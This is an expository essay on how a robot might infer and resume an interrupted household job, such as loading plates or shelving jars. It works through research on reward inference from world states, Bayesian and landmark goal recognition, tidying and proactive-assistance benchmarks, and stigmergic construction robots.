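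RLSP failed when the vase was far from Alice's route, because the unbroken vase was then no evidence that she cared about it. The robot walked straight through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because in some of the pasts it considered, her shortest route went through the vase. The intact vase then became evidence that she cared about it. Likewise, an object in the kitchen that nobody had a reason to touch reveals little about what anyone wanted.

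The choice of *T* also matters. If it is too small, Alice has taken only one or two actions, which could have served many goals. If it is too large, RLSP is still good at inferring what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoided breaking it, but it gets worse at inferring tasks. Someone who collected two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples much, because she had time to collect many more.

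A robot that has lost its task record could easily make this mistake. The relevant *T* is the length of the interrupted job, and the kitchen graph doesn't show when the job began. If the robot started moving jars at 21:30, six jars are a good ten minutes' work. If the software assumes the job began at breakfast, the same six jars suggest that nobody cared much about the shelf.

### Running the simulation backwards

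No computer could go through every possible past of a real kitchen, so Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sampled pasts instead. Their version, Deep RLSP, works backwards from the observed state. One learned model predicts which action came just before, and another predicts what the world looked like before that action. After several steps back, the algorithm simulates forwards, using its current estimate of the reward.

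The algorithm then compares the two sets of runs. Suppose the vase is intact but the current guess is that the person wants it broken. The backward runs contain an intact vase because they must end in the observed state, while the forward runs break it. The algorithm reduces the reward for broken vases and repeats the process until the two sets of runs have the same features.

Deep RLSP also learns its features, but it needs other data from the environment because, as Lindner and colleagues explain, a single state doesn't contain enough information to show which features matter. With no restrictions, the algorithm could award one point for the exact state it had observed and nothing for any other. In the kitchen, that reward would lead the robot to keep three plates in an open dishwasher.

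The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies, including a running robot called a half-cheetah. A controller trained on the true reward for running forwards scored 13,236. Given a single state of that controller in action, Deep RLSP produced a controller that scored 4,591, and with ten states the score rose to 6,917. A much cruder method, which rewards any state that resembles the observed one, scored 6,466 from a single state. For running backwards, the cruder method scored 12,443, compared with 5,730 for Deep RLSP. Simulating the past, as Deep RLSP does, was more useful for an unusual skill, balancing on the front leg. Deep RLSP learned to do this fairly well from one state, while the cruder method produced nothing like it.

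These single states held more information than a photograph would because they included the speed and direction of every joint, so a cheetah's state shows which way it is moving. The kitchen graph records each jar's position but not its motion, and the jars had all stopped by 07:00 anyway.

Lindner and colleagues also describe a case where the method should struggle. If Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to tidy it, the mess doesn't show how clean he would like it to be. An interrupted job has the same problem, since the number of plates in the dishwasher depends on when the power failed as well as on what someone wanted.

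Homes with several people are harder still, because Deep RLSP assumes that one person produced the whole scene. One person might have been loading plates while another took down jars. Lopez-Brau and colleagues asked 40 people to judge from two piles of crumbs whether one or two walkers had been in a room. The correlation between these judgments and the researchers' model fell to 0.76.

### Snapshots of unfinished work

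Some of the work on inferring preferences from a scene treats the scene as something a person chose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Somebody could have left them in a heap, so the neat row is evidence of what that person likes. In their formula, the probability of a state *x* rises with the average reward of the pasts that lead to it:

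*P*(*x* | *r*) ∝ exp(β × average of *r* over pasts ending in *x*),

where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. This suits a finished arrangement. If the shelf was half filled when the power failed, though, nobody chose to have six jars on it.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, drop the assumption that the agent has finished. They also drop the fixed *T* and consider pasts of every length. They use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each goal *g* by its likelihood, the probability of seeing the scene if that was the goal:

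*p*(*g* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *g*) × *p*(*g*).

To calculate the likelihood, they assume that the snapshot is equally likely to come from any point along the agent's path. If a path has *n* states and passes through *x* once, the chance that the snapshot shows the agent at *x* is 1/*n*.

One of their tests closely resembles the robot's problem. Someone is stacking letter blocks to spell a word when a fire alarm forces them to leave. The model has to infer from the blocks left behind which word they were spelling and which blocks they had touched. The researchers collected judgments from 200 people across all the tests, and the model's answers correlated strongly with theirs. The model is also fast because it simulates only paths that pass through the observed state. An earlier method needed more than 300,000 simulated paths per goal for a seven-by-seven grid, while this one gets similar results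 from ten.

The method still has to check every candidate goal, which is easy with three gems or a short list of words. The 20 facts about plates and jars can be combined into almost 3.5 billion goals, so someone would first have to narrow them to a list of plausible ones.

### Six jars by Bayes' rule

For the shelf, a short list of goals might be to fill it, clear it, or leave exactly six jars on it. The probabilities below are invented. The priors, which reflect how common each job is, are 0.5 for filling, 0.2 for clearing, and 0.3 for leaving six jars. A real robot would need a source for these numbers, perhaps general knowledge of homes.

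A robot filling the shelf one jar at a time passes through 13 counts, from 0 to 12. If the power is equally likely to fail at each count, the chance of finding six jars is 1/13. The chance is the same if the robot was clearing the shelf. If the goal was six jars, the robot may well have finished and stopped before the power failed, so the table gives that case a likelihood of 0.5.

| Job | Prior | Likelihood of six jars | Prior × likelihood | Probability after seeing six jars |
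|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the shelf | 0.5 | 1/13 | 0.038 | 0.19 |
| Clear the shelf | 0.2 | 1/13 | 0.015 | 0.08 |
| Leave six on the shelf | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.74 |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.204. The rounded figures add up to 1.01. Filling was the most probable explanation beforehand, but now the most probable is that the job was finished. This is because a shelf is half-full only briefly during filling or clearing, while a finished shelf can stay as it is for hours.

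The 0.5 allows for a finished job in only one of the three cases, but a robot that was filling the shelf might also have finished before the power failed. If filling and clearing each have an even chance of being finished, each unfinished count has a probability of only 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The three probabilities then become 0.12, 0.05 and 0.84, which further strengthens the case for leaving the jars alone.

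The conclusion reverses if the scene changes slightly, so that the graph shows six jars on the shelf, five in the box and one in the robot's gripper. A robot that had finished would hardly ever be holding a jar, so the jar in the gripper is good evidence that the job was unfinished. The likelihood of this scene if six was the target might be 0.01. With the other two likelihoods left at 1/13 for simplicity, the probabilities are now 0.68 for filling, 0.27 for clearing and 0.05 for six as the target.

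The half-finished scene gives no evidence about whether the jar was going onto the shelf or coming off it. Filling the shelf started out 5 to 2 more likely than clearing it, and that ratio stays the same in every version of the calculation because both jobs involve carrying jars and pass through the same counts. The robot favors filling only because of its priors, so in a household that cleared shelves more often than it filled them, the robot would draw the opposite conclusion from the same scene.

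An earlier, timestamped count would change the ratio. Suppose the memory also held "count = 4" from 21:30, and a rise from four to six is 50 times as likely during filling as during clearing. The ratio would then rise from 5:2 to 125:1. An event log like the one Bao and colleagues keep would supply such a count.

The earlier count alone wouldn't distinguish filling the shelf from a target of six, because a robot with either goal would take the shelf from four to six. The count shows the direction of change, and the jar in the gripper shows that the robot hadn't stopped. If the rise is equally likely under both goals, the two clues together give probabilities of about 0.92 for filling, 0.01 for clearing and 0.07 for a target of six. That might be enough for the robot to go ahead, or at least to ask a sensible question.

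The plates are easier because whether they are dirty or clean helps distinguish loading from unloading. Suppose that loading has a prior probability of 0.6 and unloading 0.4, and that the plates are dirty in 98% of loading jobs but only 2% of unloading jobs. Seeing dirty plates then makes loading about 74 times as probable as unloading, however many plates are in the machine. This time the robot can infer the goal mostly from the scene, but only if it already knows that people usually unload clean plates.

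### Counting landmarks

Another approach to goal inference uses landmarks rather than probabilities. Landmarks are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches a goal. If the goal is to get a cup from a locked cupboard, for example, one landmark is that the cupboard is open. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, work out the landmarks for each candidate goal and then check how many the agent has reached.

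In their main example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. An observer knows the starting arrangement and sees the person take only two actions, lifting E off A and putting it on D. Together, the starting arrangement and these actions reach six of the ten landmarks for RED, five of the ten for BED and five of the eleven for SAD. A program that picks the word with the highest percentage chooses RED, at 60%, over BED at 50% and SAD at 45%.

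Pereira and colleagues note that their method can use observed facts as well as actions, so it seems suitable for a scene graph, but it also needs the starting state. Without one, the percentages can mislead. Counting only the facts in the goals themselves, "all plates in dishwasher_1" is 3/8 complete in the kitchen, and "all plates on counter_1" is 5/8 complete. The program would therefore identify the task as unloading the dishwasher, even though the plates are dirty. For the jars, filling and clearing are each 6/12 complete, while "jars 1 to 6 on the shelf and the rest in the box" is 12/12 complete.

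The score measures only how close the scene is to each goal, so a goal that has been true all week scores 100%, even if nobody did anything to bring it about. If the robot had a record that all eight plates started on the counter, it could infer that "all plates on counter_1" doesn't explain why three are in the dishwasher.

Observing more of an agent's actions makes its goal much easier to recognize. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave programs some or all of an agent's action sequence and a list of candidate goals, about 14 on average. The landmark method included the right goal among its top choices 45% of the time when given only 10% of the actions, and 99% of the time when given all of them.

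The language models varied in how well they used the extra evidence. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests, rose from 47% to 79%. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B went from 67% to 97%, although its early score is inflated because it returned almost five tied goals per problem. The older GPT-4o scored 44% with a tenth of the actions and 45% with all of them, and did worse in between. Gusmão and colleagues take such a failure to improve as a sign that a model relies on prior assumptions about typical goals. A household robot using such a model might give the same plausible answer whatever the evidence showed.

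All these programs had a list of goals to choose from, which makes the problem easier. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports a benchmark in which models infer the goal of someone wearing a recording device, using video, sound, digital information and a history of earlier observations. People picked the right goal from a list 93% of the time, and the best model did so 84% of the time. When models had to come up with goals themselves, only 55% of their suggestions were relevant. Models have improved since mid-2025, but the difference between choosing a goal and coming up with one still matters for the robot in the kitchen, which has no list to choose from.

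### Goals that produce the same behaviour

Even a complete video of the evening might not be enough to identify the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Behaviour depends on both what an agent wants and how it turns wants into actions, but an observer sees only the behaviour. A person who carries jars to the shelf may want them there and be acting sensibly, or may want the shelf empty and always do the opposite of what would help. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones like the second, so an observer has to assume something about how the agent makes decisions.

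RLSP assumes that Alice is roughly rational. A robot trying to work out its own interrupted job has an advantage, because its engineers know how its planner works. If the planner always returns a short plan for its goal, a robot that was carrying jars to the shelf was not trying to clear the shelf. This advantage disappears if a person did part of the work.

Even when the planner is known, different goals can lead it to do exactly the same thing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which differences between reward functions various kinds of data cannot reveal. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best. The paper also shows that the remaining uncertainty may be harmless for one use of the inferred reward and harmful for another.

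With twelve jars and twelve places, "fill shelf_1" and "empty box_1" require the same moves, so nobody could tell from a recording of the robot at work which goal it had. At 07:00 the difference doesn't matter, because the robot should put the remaining six jars on the shelf either way. But if someone adds four new jars to the box overnight, a robot filling the shelf can stop after six jars and leave four in the box, while a robot emptying the box has to find somewhere else to put those four.

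## Can general knowledge of homes supply the missing goal?

General knowledge of homes could replace the invented priors in the jar calculation. Most people who walked into the kitchen at 07:00 would load the plates without asking whose job it had been, and a robot that had learned enough about how people run their homes might do the same.

### Tidying without a list

Two projects from 2022 tried to give robots general knowledge of homes. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) put a simulated robot in an untidy house it had never seen and did not tell it what to move. Each house contained seven to ten movable objects, three to five of them in the wrong place.

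The researchers used judgments from 372 people to decide when an object is in the wrong place. Each participant saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's surfaces into three groups: where the object might be before someone tidied up, where it would be afterwards, and where it would hardly ever be. Ten people judged each object-room pair. An object counts as misplaced if more than half of them put its location in the first group, and as correctly placed if more than half put it in the second.

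The robot doesn't see the votes for the objects in its test. It scores how well an object suits each room and each surface in that room, using RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and a small network trained on the votes for other objects. If the object's current surface scores below a threshold, the robot treats the object as misplaced and carries it to the best surface in the most likely room.

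The robot put 30% of objects from kinds it had met in training in a correct place, and 23% of objects from new kinds. It got a whole house right about 1% of the time. Some failures occurred because the robot couldn't find things. When the researchers gave it a complete map of every object, success rose to 44% for familiar objects and 32% for new ones. Those figures better indicate how a robot with a good world memory would perform, because it would already know where things are. The remaining mistakes came from the robot's judgment of what belongs where.

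Even a robot that always followed majority opinion would disappoint many people. Kant and colleagues also tested a robot that had the full map and the votes, so it put every object where most people wanted it. On average, only about 65% of the annotators agreed with each placement. Opinions differed most over things like fruit, medicine and packaged food, and the jars in the kitchen may well belong to that group.

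*TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022) takes its standard for where objects belong from tidy rooms instead of votes. Its robot, also simulated, classifies each object as in or out of place using the object's appearance and sentences about its surroundings, such as "The alarm clock is on the sofa". To choose a destination, the robot links the scene graph of the room to a second graph built from five tidy houses. A network trained on fifteen other tidy houses then uses both graphs to predict what type of furniture the object belongs on.

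In paired comparisons, human judges preferred TIDEE's placements to the messy ones 92% of the time, but to the most common place for that kind of object only 54% of the time. They preferred TIDEE's placements to the layout that the simulator's designers had chosen 34% of the time, where 50% would have been a tie.

Many of TIDEE's errors in spotting misplaced objects came from its vision. On a standard measure of detection accuracy, the full system scored 39 out of 100 for such objects. A classifier that used only sentences generated from exact positions and labels scored 85. An accurate scene graph therefore gives a robot much of what it needs to notice that something is in an unusual place.

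Users can also change TIDEE's standard. The researchers briefly retrained the classifier on the sentence "alarm clock is supported by desk", labelled as out of place. In three test rooms with a clock on a desk, the classifier's confidence that the clock was out of place rose from about 0.1 to between 0.62 and 0.76. This gives the robot one user's lasting preference about clocks in general, but not a record of any job.

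Both projects deal with where objects are and mostly ignore their state. TIDEE does not consider whether objects are open or closed, and the Housekeep participants judged places for a plate, not specifically a dirty one. A robot that followed their votes exactly might put plates 4 to 8 in a cupboard without washing them.

General-purpose language models now do much of what these specially trained networks did. *HELPER-X* (Sarch, Somani and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 write the tidying plan from a few examples, with no training on tidy rooms. On TIDEE's test, it moved 2.2 objects correctly on average, compared with 2.7 for TIDEE and 2.0 for a method that chose destinations at random. Current models are far stronger than that version of GPT-4 and would very likely avoid putting dirty plates in cupboards. But a better score on this test would be little evidence of how well they handle interrupted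 jobs, because of how the rooms became untidy.

### Messes with no job behind them

TIDEE makes a room untidy by moving objects to random spots and then dropping or pushing them. Housekeep puts its misplaced objects where people said such things turn up before tidying. Nobody in either simulation is partway through a task, so there is no interrupted task to recover, and putting everything in its normal place is always right.

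An interrupted job often leaves things in unusual places for a reason. Someone halfway through baking has flour, eggs and a bowl on the counter. A robot with a perfect Housekeep score would put them all away, and the baker would have to get them out again.

Tidying robots also start with a goal, because their designers decided in advance that misplaced objects should be put back. The robots infer which objects to move from the state of the room. A planner that knew where plates belong but had no goal would do nothing.

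### A request that leaves most of the task unsaid

A robot can infer much more of the goal if somebody makes even a vague request. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TASKGROUND*, give the example of a grandmother who tells her robot that rain is coming into the office, that her grandson is about to call, and that she would like her cup and the small table ready there. She doesn't mention the open window or say that the cup and table are dirty. The robot should work out from the scene graph that it has to close the window, clean the table and the cup, and then put the cup on the table.

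The TaskGround system does this in three stages. In the "ground" stage, a language model reads the request and a room-by-room inventory of the home, then picks out the objects that might matter. Ordinary code retrieves those objects from the scene graph, along with their rooms and the relations between them. In the "infer" stage, the language model turns the request and this smaller graph into an ordered list of goal conditions, such as "cup clean" and "cup on table". Fixed household rules add steps that the model tends to leave out, such as shutting the dishwasher before switching it on. In the "execute" stage, a program with no language model converts each condition into actions, including opening doors and fetching cloths when needed.

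The program in the last stage is close to a goal-agnostic planner, so the goal has to come from the first two stages.

Li and colleagues tested the system on FullHome, a set of 400 simulated household tasks. Of these, 300 take place in the same apartment in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with the objects rearranged for each task. The other 100 use homes from BEHAVIOR. Some tasks require only the right final state, while others also require the robot to do things in a certain order. The table compares TaskGround with "direct" prompting, in which the model gets the whole scene and writes out the actions itself. GPT-5 was a leading model in 2025, and Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run locally.

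| Model and method | VirtualHome, final state only | VirtualHome, order also counts | BEHAVIOR, final state only | BEHAVIOR, order also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 45.5% | 26.0% | 46.2% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5, TaskGround | 73.5% | 46.0% | 64.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, direct | 0.0% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TaskGround | 47.5% | 29.0% | 43.1% | 40.0% |

A shorter scene accounts for only part of the gain. In the VirtualHome tasks where only the final state counts, Qwen recovered 18% of the hidden task conditions from the full scene, 44% from the smaller graph when it still had to write the actions itself, and 79% with the full system, in which it wrote goals instead. GPT-5 recovered 78%, 82% and 91%, respectively. Where order also counted, the smaller graph alone made Qwen slightly worse, because it wrote longer plans with more mistakes. Success also fell when the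 researchers removed the household rules. When they gave the model exactly the right part of the scene, success rose but was still well short of perfect.

These results show that a language model can fill in a lot that a user leaves out, but every robot in the comparison received a request. In one task, the user says they are going to bed and would like the place dark, with no screens glowing, so the robot has to find and switch off two table lamps, two other lights, a television and a computer. Without that request, the devices being on would not be evidence that anybody wanted them off.

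The reviewers also removed tasks with ambiguous intent, which makes the test fair but excludes cases like the jars. If the user came down at 07:00 and said, "Could you finish the jars?", the robot would learn that the job was unfinished but not whether the jars were going into a box or onto a shelf. If the user added that the food bank's van was coming at eight, the robot could use general knowledge to infer that they were going into the box, since people box food to give it away.

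### Robots that act before anyone asks

Two studies from autumn 2026 remove the request. Both replace it with knowledge of what a particular person usually does.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) describes GAP, a system that watches a household and tries to move things before the user needs them. Its input is a log that records the time, object, origin and destination of each move, such as milk going from the fridge to the table at 08:20. A language model divides each day's log into activities and names them, for example "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". GAP learns the usual order and timing of the moves in each activity. It then keeps 1,000 guesses about what the user is doing now, and a separate network predicts what they will do next.

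GAP uses these predictions to list possible moves and drops any with a probability of 0.1 or less. It scores the rest on whether the earlier steps have happened, whether the time is right, and how often the user has accepted that placement before. If the user undoes a move, GAP becomes less likely to repeat it that day. If no move passes, the robot moves nothing.

The test used simulated users with routines based on three households. Scripted users continued their routines, fetching each object from wherever the robot had left it. Users played by a language model could accept the robot's move, undo it, or take the object somewhere else. "Net actions saved" is the share of the user's normal moves that the robot made unnecessary, minus the extra moves needed to undo its mistakes. "Disturbed actions" are moves the user still had to make, but from the wrong starting place because of the robot.

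| Robot | Net actions saved, responsive user | Disturbed actions, responsive user | Net actions saved, scripted user | Disturbed actions, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Plain language model | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Robot that knows the user's next moves | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

The plain language model had up to two weeks of the user's history and general knowledge of how homes work. Users who could object still had to undo so much of what it did that they made about 2.7 times as many moves as they would have with no robot. The model was GPT-4o mini, which was small and old by late 2026, so a current model might do much better. But GAP used the same model to name activities, so the difference between the two came from how GAP organized the history and decided when to act.

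Even GAP was often wrong. With responsive users, its precision was 0.62 for help with the current activity and 0.53 for preparation for a later one, so roughly four to five in every ten of its moves were unhelpful. Older tests would have hidden much of this error because they compared predictions with a fixed recording of the user. When Patel and Chernova tested SLaTe-PRO, an earlier system, that way, it scored 0.634 on a combined measure of accuracy. It scored 0.216 when its mistakes changed the room and the user reacted to them.

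*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that helps a real person at a desk. Once a second, a vision-language model looks at five camera frames from the last eight seconds and either names a task or answers that no action is needed. A second model controls the arm. The first model also reads a written memory of the user's routine. This memory lists phases such as preparing a meal, eating and working, along with the cues that call for help in each phase and the events that end it. Every evening, the system reviews the day's video and revises the memory.

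The robot has the memory because the scene is ambiguous. An empty bowl on the desk may mean that the user is about to have breakfast and needs the cereal, or that they have finished and want the bowl taken away. If two people each set out a mug, one may want coffee and the other hot water for tea. Lee and colleagues write that "the missing information is not in the scene but in the individual user's habits".

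In the tests, the same person went through one breakfast routine on five days. Without the memory, the model almost never offered milk after the user poured cereal, and even on the fifth day it recognized only about 1% of the moments when it should offer milk. With the memory, it recognized 87% on the second day and 69% on the fifth.

The system also became more intrusive as it learned. On the first day, it held back in 90% of the frames that called for no action. By the fifth and last day, that had fallen to 74%, compared with 85% for the model without memory. The system therefore proposed an unwanted task in about 30 of that day's 118 frames, though the frames were a second apart, so a single mistaken offer may account for several of them. This happened partly because the user sometimes picked up a familiar object without meaning to start the usual next step. Lee and colleagues say that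 the robot should often ask in such cases, but their system cannot.

Both systems also have built-in aims. GAP is designed to save the user effort, and Lee and colleagues give their model the same instruction every second to help the user before they ask. More importantly for the kitchen, both systems rely on a record of what people did on earlier days, which the robot doesn't have at 07:00.

### The usual goal and the interrupted one

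A robot can use general knowledge to infer the usual goal, which is what most people would want done with a scene like this one, but to resume a task it needs the interrupted goal, which is what this user had asked for before the power failed. The two are often the same. People usually want dirty plates washed, and loading the dishwasher was very probably the job at 21:40. The robot would also infer that the shelf should be filled, since a shelf with twelve places, six jars and an open box of six more suggest that somebody was unpacking the shopping.

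Now suppose the user had asked the robot to pack the jars for a food bank, and six were in the box when the power failed. The graph is the same as if the robot had been unpacking, so a robot that follows the usual goal puts the six jars back on the shelf. The user finds an empty box and has to start again.

Better general knowledge would not solve this. A robot with perfect general knowledge might know that one in ten such scenes comes from packing, but it couldn't tell from the graph that this was one of them. Knowing the household's routine could make matters worse, because if the family unpacks jars every Friday, the routine is further evidence for filling the shelf. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect when their user switched to a different routine. On the first day, the robot with the old memory was worse at identifying the right tasks than the model with no memory, although it caught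 up after one evening's revision. An interrupted donation may happen only once, in which case a correction made that evening would come too late to help.

GAP also has difficulty with interruptions. It drops an activity when it has seen no matching moves for a while, which makes sense when a person has moved on to something else. After a night without power, it would probably have dropped the evening's activity and started predicting breakfast.

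A robot that achieves the usual goal can easily seem to have recovered the interrupted one. A robot that loads dirty plates because most households want clean ones would do so even if no job had been interrupted and guests had simply left the plates there. To tell the difference, a tester could run jobs in pairs, such as filling a shelf and clearing it, and stop both jobs at the same scene. A robot with only the graph and general knowledge would have no basis for treating the two jobs differently. If it always chose filling as the usual goal, it would finish every filling job and ruin every clearing job, scoring 50%. Neither Housekeep nor FullHome contains such pairs. Housekeep scores robots against the majority's preference, and FullHome always supplies a request.

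Recovering the interrupted goal is not always necessary. What matters in practice is how likely the usual goal is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose that the jars were either going onto the shelf or into the box, and count each jar moved as one unit of work. If the robot fills the shelf and that was the job, it saves the user six moves. If the job was packing, it costs the user six extra moves. With a probability *p* that the job was filling, the expected saving is

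6*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 6.

If the robot asks first, and answering takes as much effort as moving one jar, it saves 6 − 1 = 5 moves whichever job it was. Guessing saves 12*p* − 6 moves on average, so it is better only if *p* is above 11/12, or about 92%. The earlier odds of 5 to 2 in favor of filling give a *p* of about 0.71 and an expected saving of about 2.6 moves, so the robot should ask.

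For the plates, however, guessing is better than asking. Loading the last five saves five moves if the job was loading and wastes five if it was unloading. If *p* is the probability that it was loading, the expected saving is 10*p* − 5 moves, compared with 4 for asking, so guessing is better when *p* is above 90%. By the earlier estimate, loading is about 74 times as probable as unloading, so *p* is nearly 99% and the robot can load the dishwasher without waking anyone.

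## Can fixed rules finish a job from the traces of earlier work?

A robot can sometimes finish an interrupted job without working out what the job was, just by following a suitable standing rule, such as "load any dirty plate". Many insects build their nests in roughly this way, and a team at Harvard University has made robots that build with foam bricks in a similar way.

### Nests without a plan

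In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term "stigmergy" to explain how termites rebuild their nests. No termite directs the others. Each one responds to the structure it finds by changing it, and that change prompts another response from the same termite or a different one.

In *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe how termites build pillars. Termites drop soil pellets carrying a pheromone, a chemical that leads termites to drop more pellets in the same place, so a heap that happens to reach a certain size grows into a pillar. If there are too few termites, the pheromone fades before the next termite arrives and no pillar forms. Pheromones may be only part of the explanation. Carey, Bardunias and colleagues (2021) write in *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* that recent work suggests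 humidity plays a key role in how some species expand their mounds.

Stigmergy also works for an animal on its own. A solitary wasp of the genus *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over the entrance to its nest in five stages. It builds a stem 3 cm long, curves it, flares the end into a rim, widens the rim on one side and then builds the sides downwards to form a bell. The result of each stage triggers the next. After the fifth stage, nothing on the funnel triggers more building, so the wasp stops. Theraulaz and Bonabeau point out that if a wasp can't tell its own work from another's, it could take over a half-built funnel at any stage.

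A 1978 experiment shows the limits of this method. Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The wasp examined the damage several times, then built a second funnel over the hole. A round hole normally triggers the first stage, because the nest entrance is also a round hole.

Heylighen argues in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (2016) that traces get tasks done in the right order without planning or control. In *Stigmergy*, an essay for general readers, Heylighen adds that a trace is both a memory of what someone has done and a signal of what still needs doing. If so, six jars on a shelf with twelve places might signal that six more should be added.

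Heylighen gives the example of Wikipedia, where a reader who notices a mistake or omission corrects it, and the new version prompts the next reader to improve it further. But a reader must know roughly what the article should contain to notice an omission. The response to a wasp's unfinished funnel also depends on which animal finds it. A bare mud stem prompts a *Paralastor* wasp to add a curve, but a beetle would walk over it.

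Sims (2025) argues in *Traces of thinking* that traces coordinate the work from moment to moment, while slower processes such as evolution set the tasks and make animals sensitive to the right traces. On this account, the funnel shows how far the work has got, but the aim comes from the wasp's evolutionary history. For a robot, the aim would have to come from its engineers or users.

### Robots that build like termites

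*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes TERMES, a system of small climbing robots that build a structure the user chooses. No central computer directs the robots, and they have no map of what is already there. Infrared sensors read patterns on the bricks and detect steep drops, a tilt sensor shows when the robot is climbing, and ultrasound measures the distance to the structure and to other robots. Each robot starts from a "seed" brick and tracks its position by counting the bricks it crosses.

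Before work begins, a program called a compiler turns the user's design into a "structpath", a floor plan that gives the number of bricks wanted at each site and the one direction in which robots may travel between each pair of neighbouring sites. The compiler tries different sets of directions and rejects any that contain a loop or a site that robots couldn't both reach and leave. Every robot gets a copy of the finished structpath.

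All the robots then repeat the same routine. They fetch a brick, circle the structure until they find the seed, climb on and follow the permitted directions. At each site, the robot compares the current height *h* with the desired height *H*. It may add a brick only if three conditions hold:

- *h* is less than *H*.
- Every neighbouring site that leads into this one is either higher than it or already at its own desired height.
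- Every neighbouring site that this one leads to is at the same height, unless the design calls for a difference of more than one brick between them.

If so, the robot moves to the next site and places its brick on the site it just left. The second and third conditions prevent cliffs that robots couldn't climb and gaps they couldn't fill. Werfel and colleagues prove that if the compiler finds a structpath, any number of robots following these rules will complete the structure.

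Suppose the path runs from the seed to site A and then to site B. One user wants two bricks at A and one at B, and another wants one brick at each.

| Bricks at A | Bricks at B | Next brick if the design is 2 and 1 | Next brick if the design is 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | A |
| 1 | 0 | B | B |
| 1 | 1 | A | none |
| 2 | 1 | none | (does not arise) |

A robot with no memory of its earlier work could resume from any row if it still had its structpath. Without it, the robot couldn't tell whether the job was finished at the third row or needed another brick.

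In one demonstration, three real robots started with a partly built castle and added nine bricks in 23 minutes without an error. In another, people added and removed bricks while the robots worked. The changes fitted the building rules, and the robots needed no special procedure to handle them.

In a longer test, one robot built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours. Serious errors interrupted it six times, such as a fall from the structure or a low battery that it had failed to report. Each time, the researchers put the robot back on the ground and reset it without a brick, and it resumed building. People also corrected minor errors by hand. This resembles the kitchen case, except that the TERMES robot still had its design after the reset.

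No robot has a task of its own, so work continues when one is removed. In Science News' *Termite-inspired robots build structures without central command*, Werfel says that if some robots are lost, "the rest will keep going". The others will eventually reach any site a lost robot would have filled, and they all have the same target height for it.

### Where TERMES keeps its goal

The goal is in the structpath. The building routine is the same for every structure, so a user who wants a pyramid instead of a castle changes only the structpath. Werfel told Live Science that robots check where the bricks already are and where others are "supposed to be", but the existing bricks don't show where the others should go. *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2011) gives a simpler version of the routine, in which one of the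 conditions for adding a block is "plan specifies block here".

Other builders work without a description of the finished structure. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe simulated insects that carry only a table of rules. Each rule specifies which type of brick to add when the insect finds a particular arrangement of nearby bricks. With tables of 12 to 39 rules, the insects built structures that resemble the nests of several wasp species.

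The rules still determine what gets built. In a simulation of a paper wasp's comb, simulated wasps could add a cell wherever two or three walls already stood. When they did so at every opportunity, the comb had an uneven outline with several lobes. When they followed the probabilities measured in real wasps, 0.057 for two walls and 0.55 for three, the comb was round. Insects with different rules would therefore finish the same half-built comb differently.

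### One rule for the shelf

The same approach works for the kitchen shelf. Suppose the robot's only rule is to place a jar whenever there is a gap on the shelf and a jar in the box. It has no planner, no task record and no memory of moving jars. At 07:00 it finds six gaps and six jars in the box, so it places a jar, checks again and repeats until the shelf is full.

If the shelf starts with *s* jars and the box with *b*, the number on the shelf at the end is

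min(12, *s* + *b*).

There are twelve jars in total, so the shelf always ends up full, whether it started with no jars, six or eleven. The starting number affects only how many moves the robot makes. The job ends when the rule stops firing. The designer set that end point as the objective by writing the rule, and the jars on the shelf record the progress toward it.

With this rule, the robot can finish an interrupted filling job without knowing how many jars it moved last night, or even that it moved any. But the robot will do just as much work under the rule when the interrupted job was something else.

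| Interrupted job | Rule that moves jars from box to shelf | Rule that moves jars from shelf to box |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the shelf | finishes the job | reverses it |
| Empty the shelf | reverses the job | finishes it |
| Leave six jars on the shelf | adds six too many | removes six too many |

Installing both rules wouldn't help, because the robot could move the same jar up and down forever. More rules wouldn't help either if they use only the 07:00 graph, which is the same whichever job was interrupted. Even calling an empty spot a "gap" assumes that the shelf should be full, as "half-stocked" does, whereas someone emptying the shelf would call the same spot "clear".

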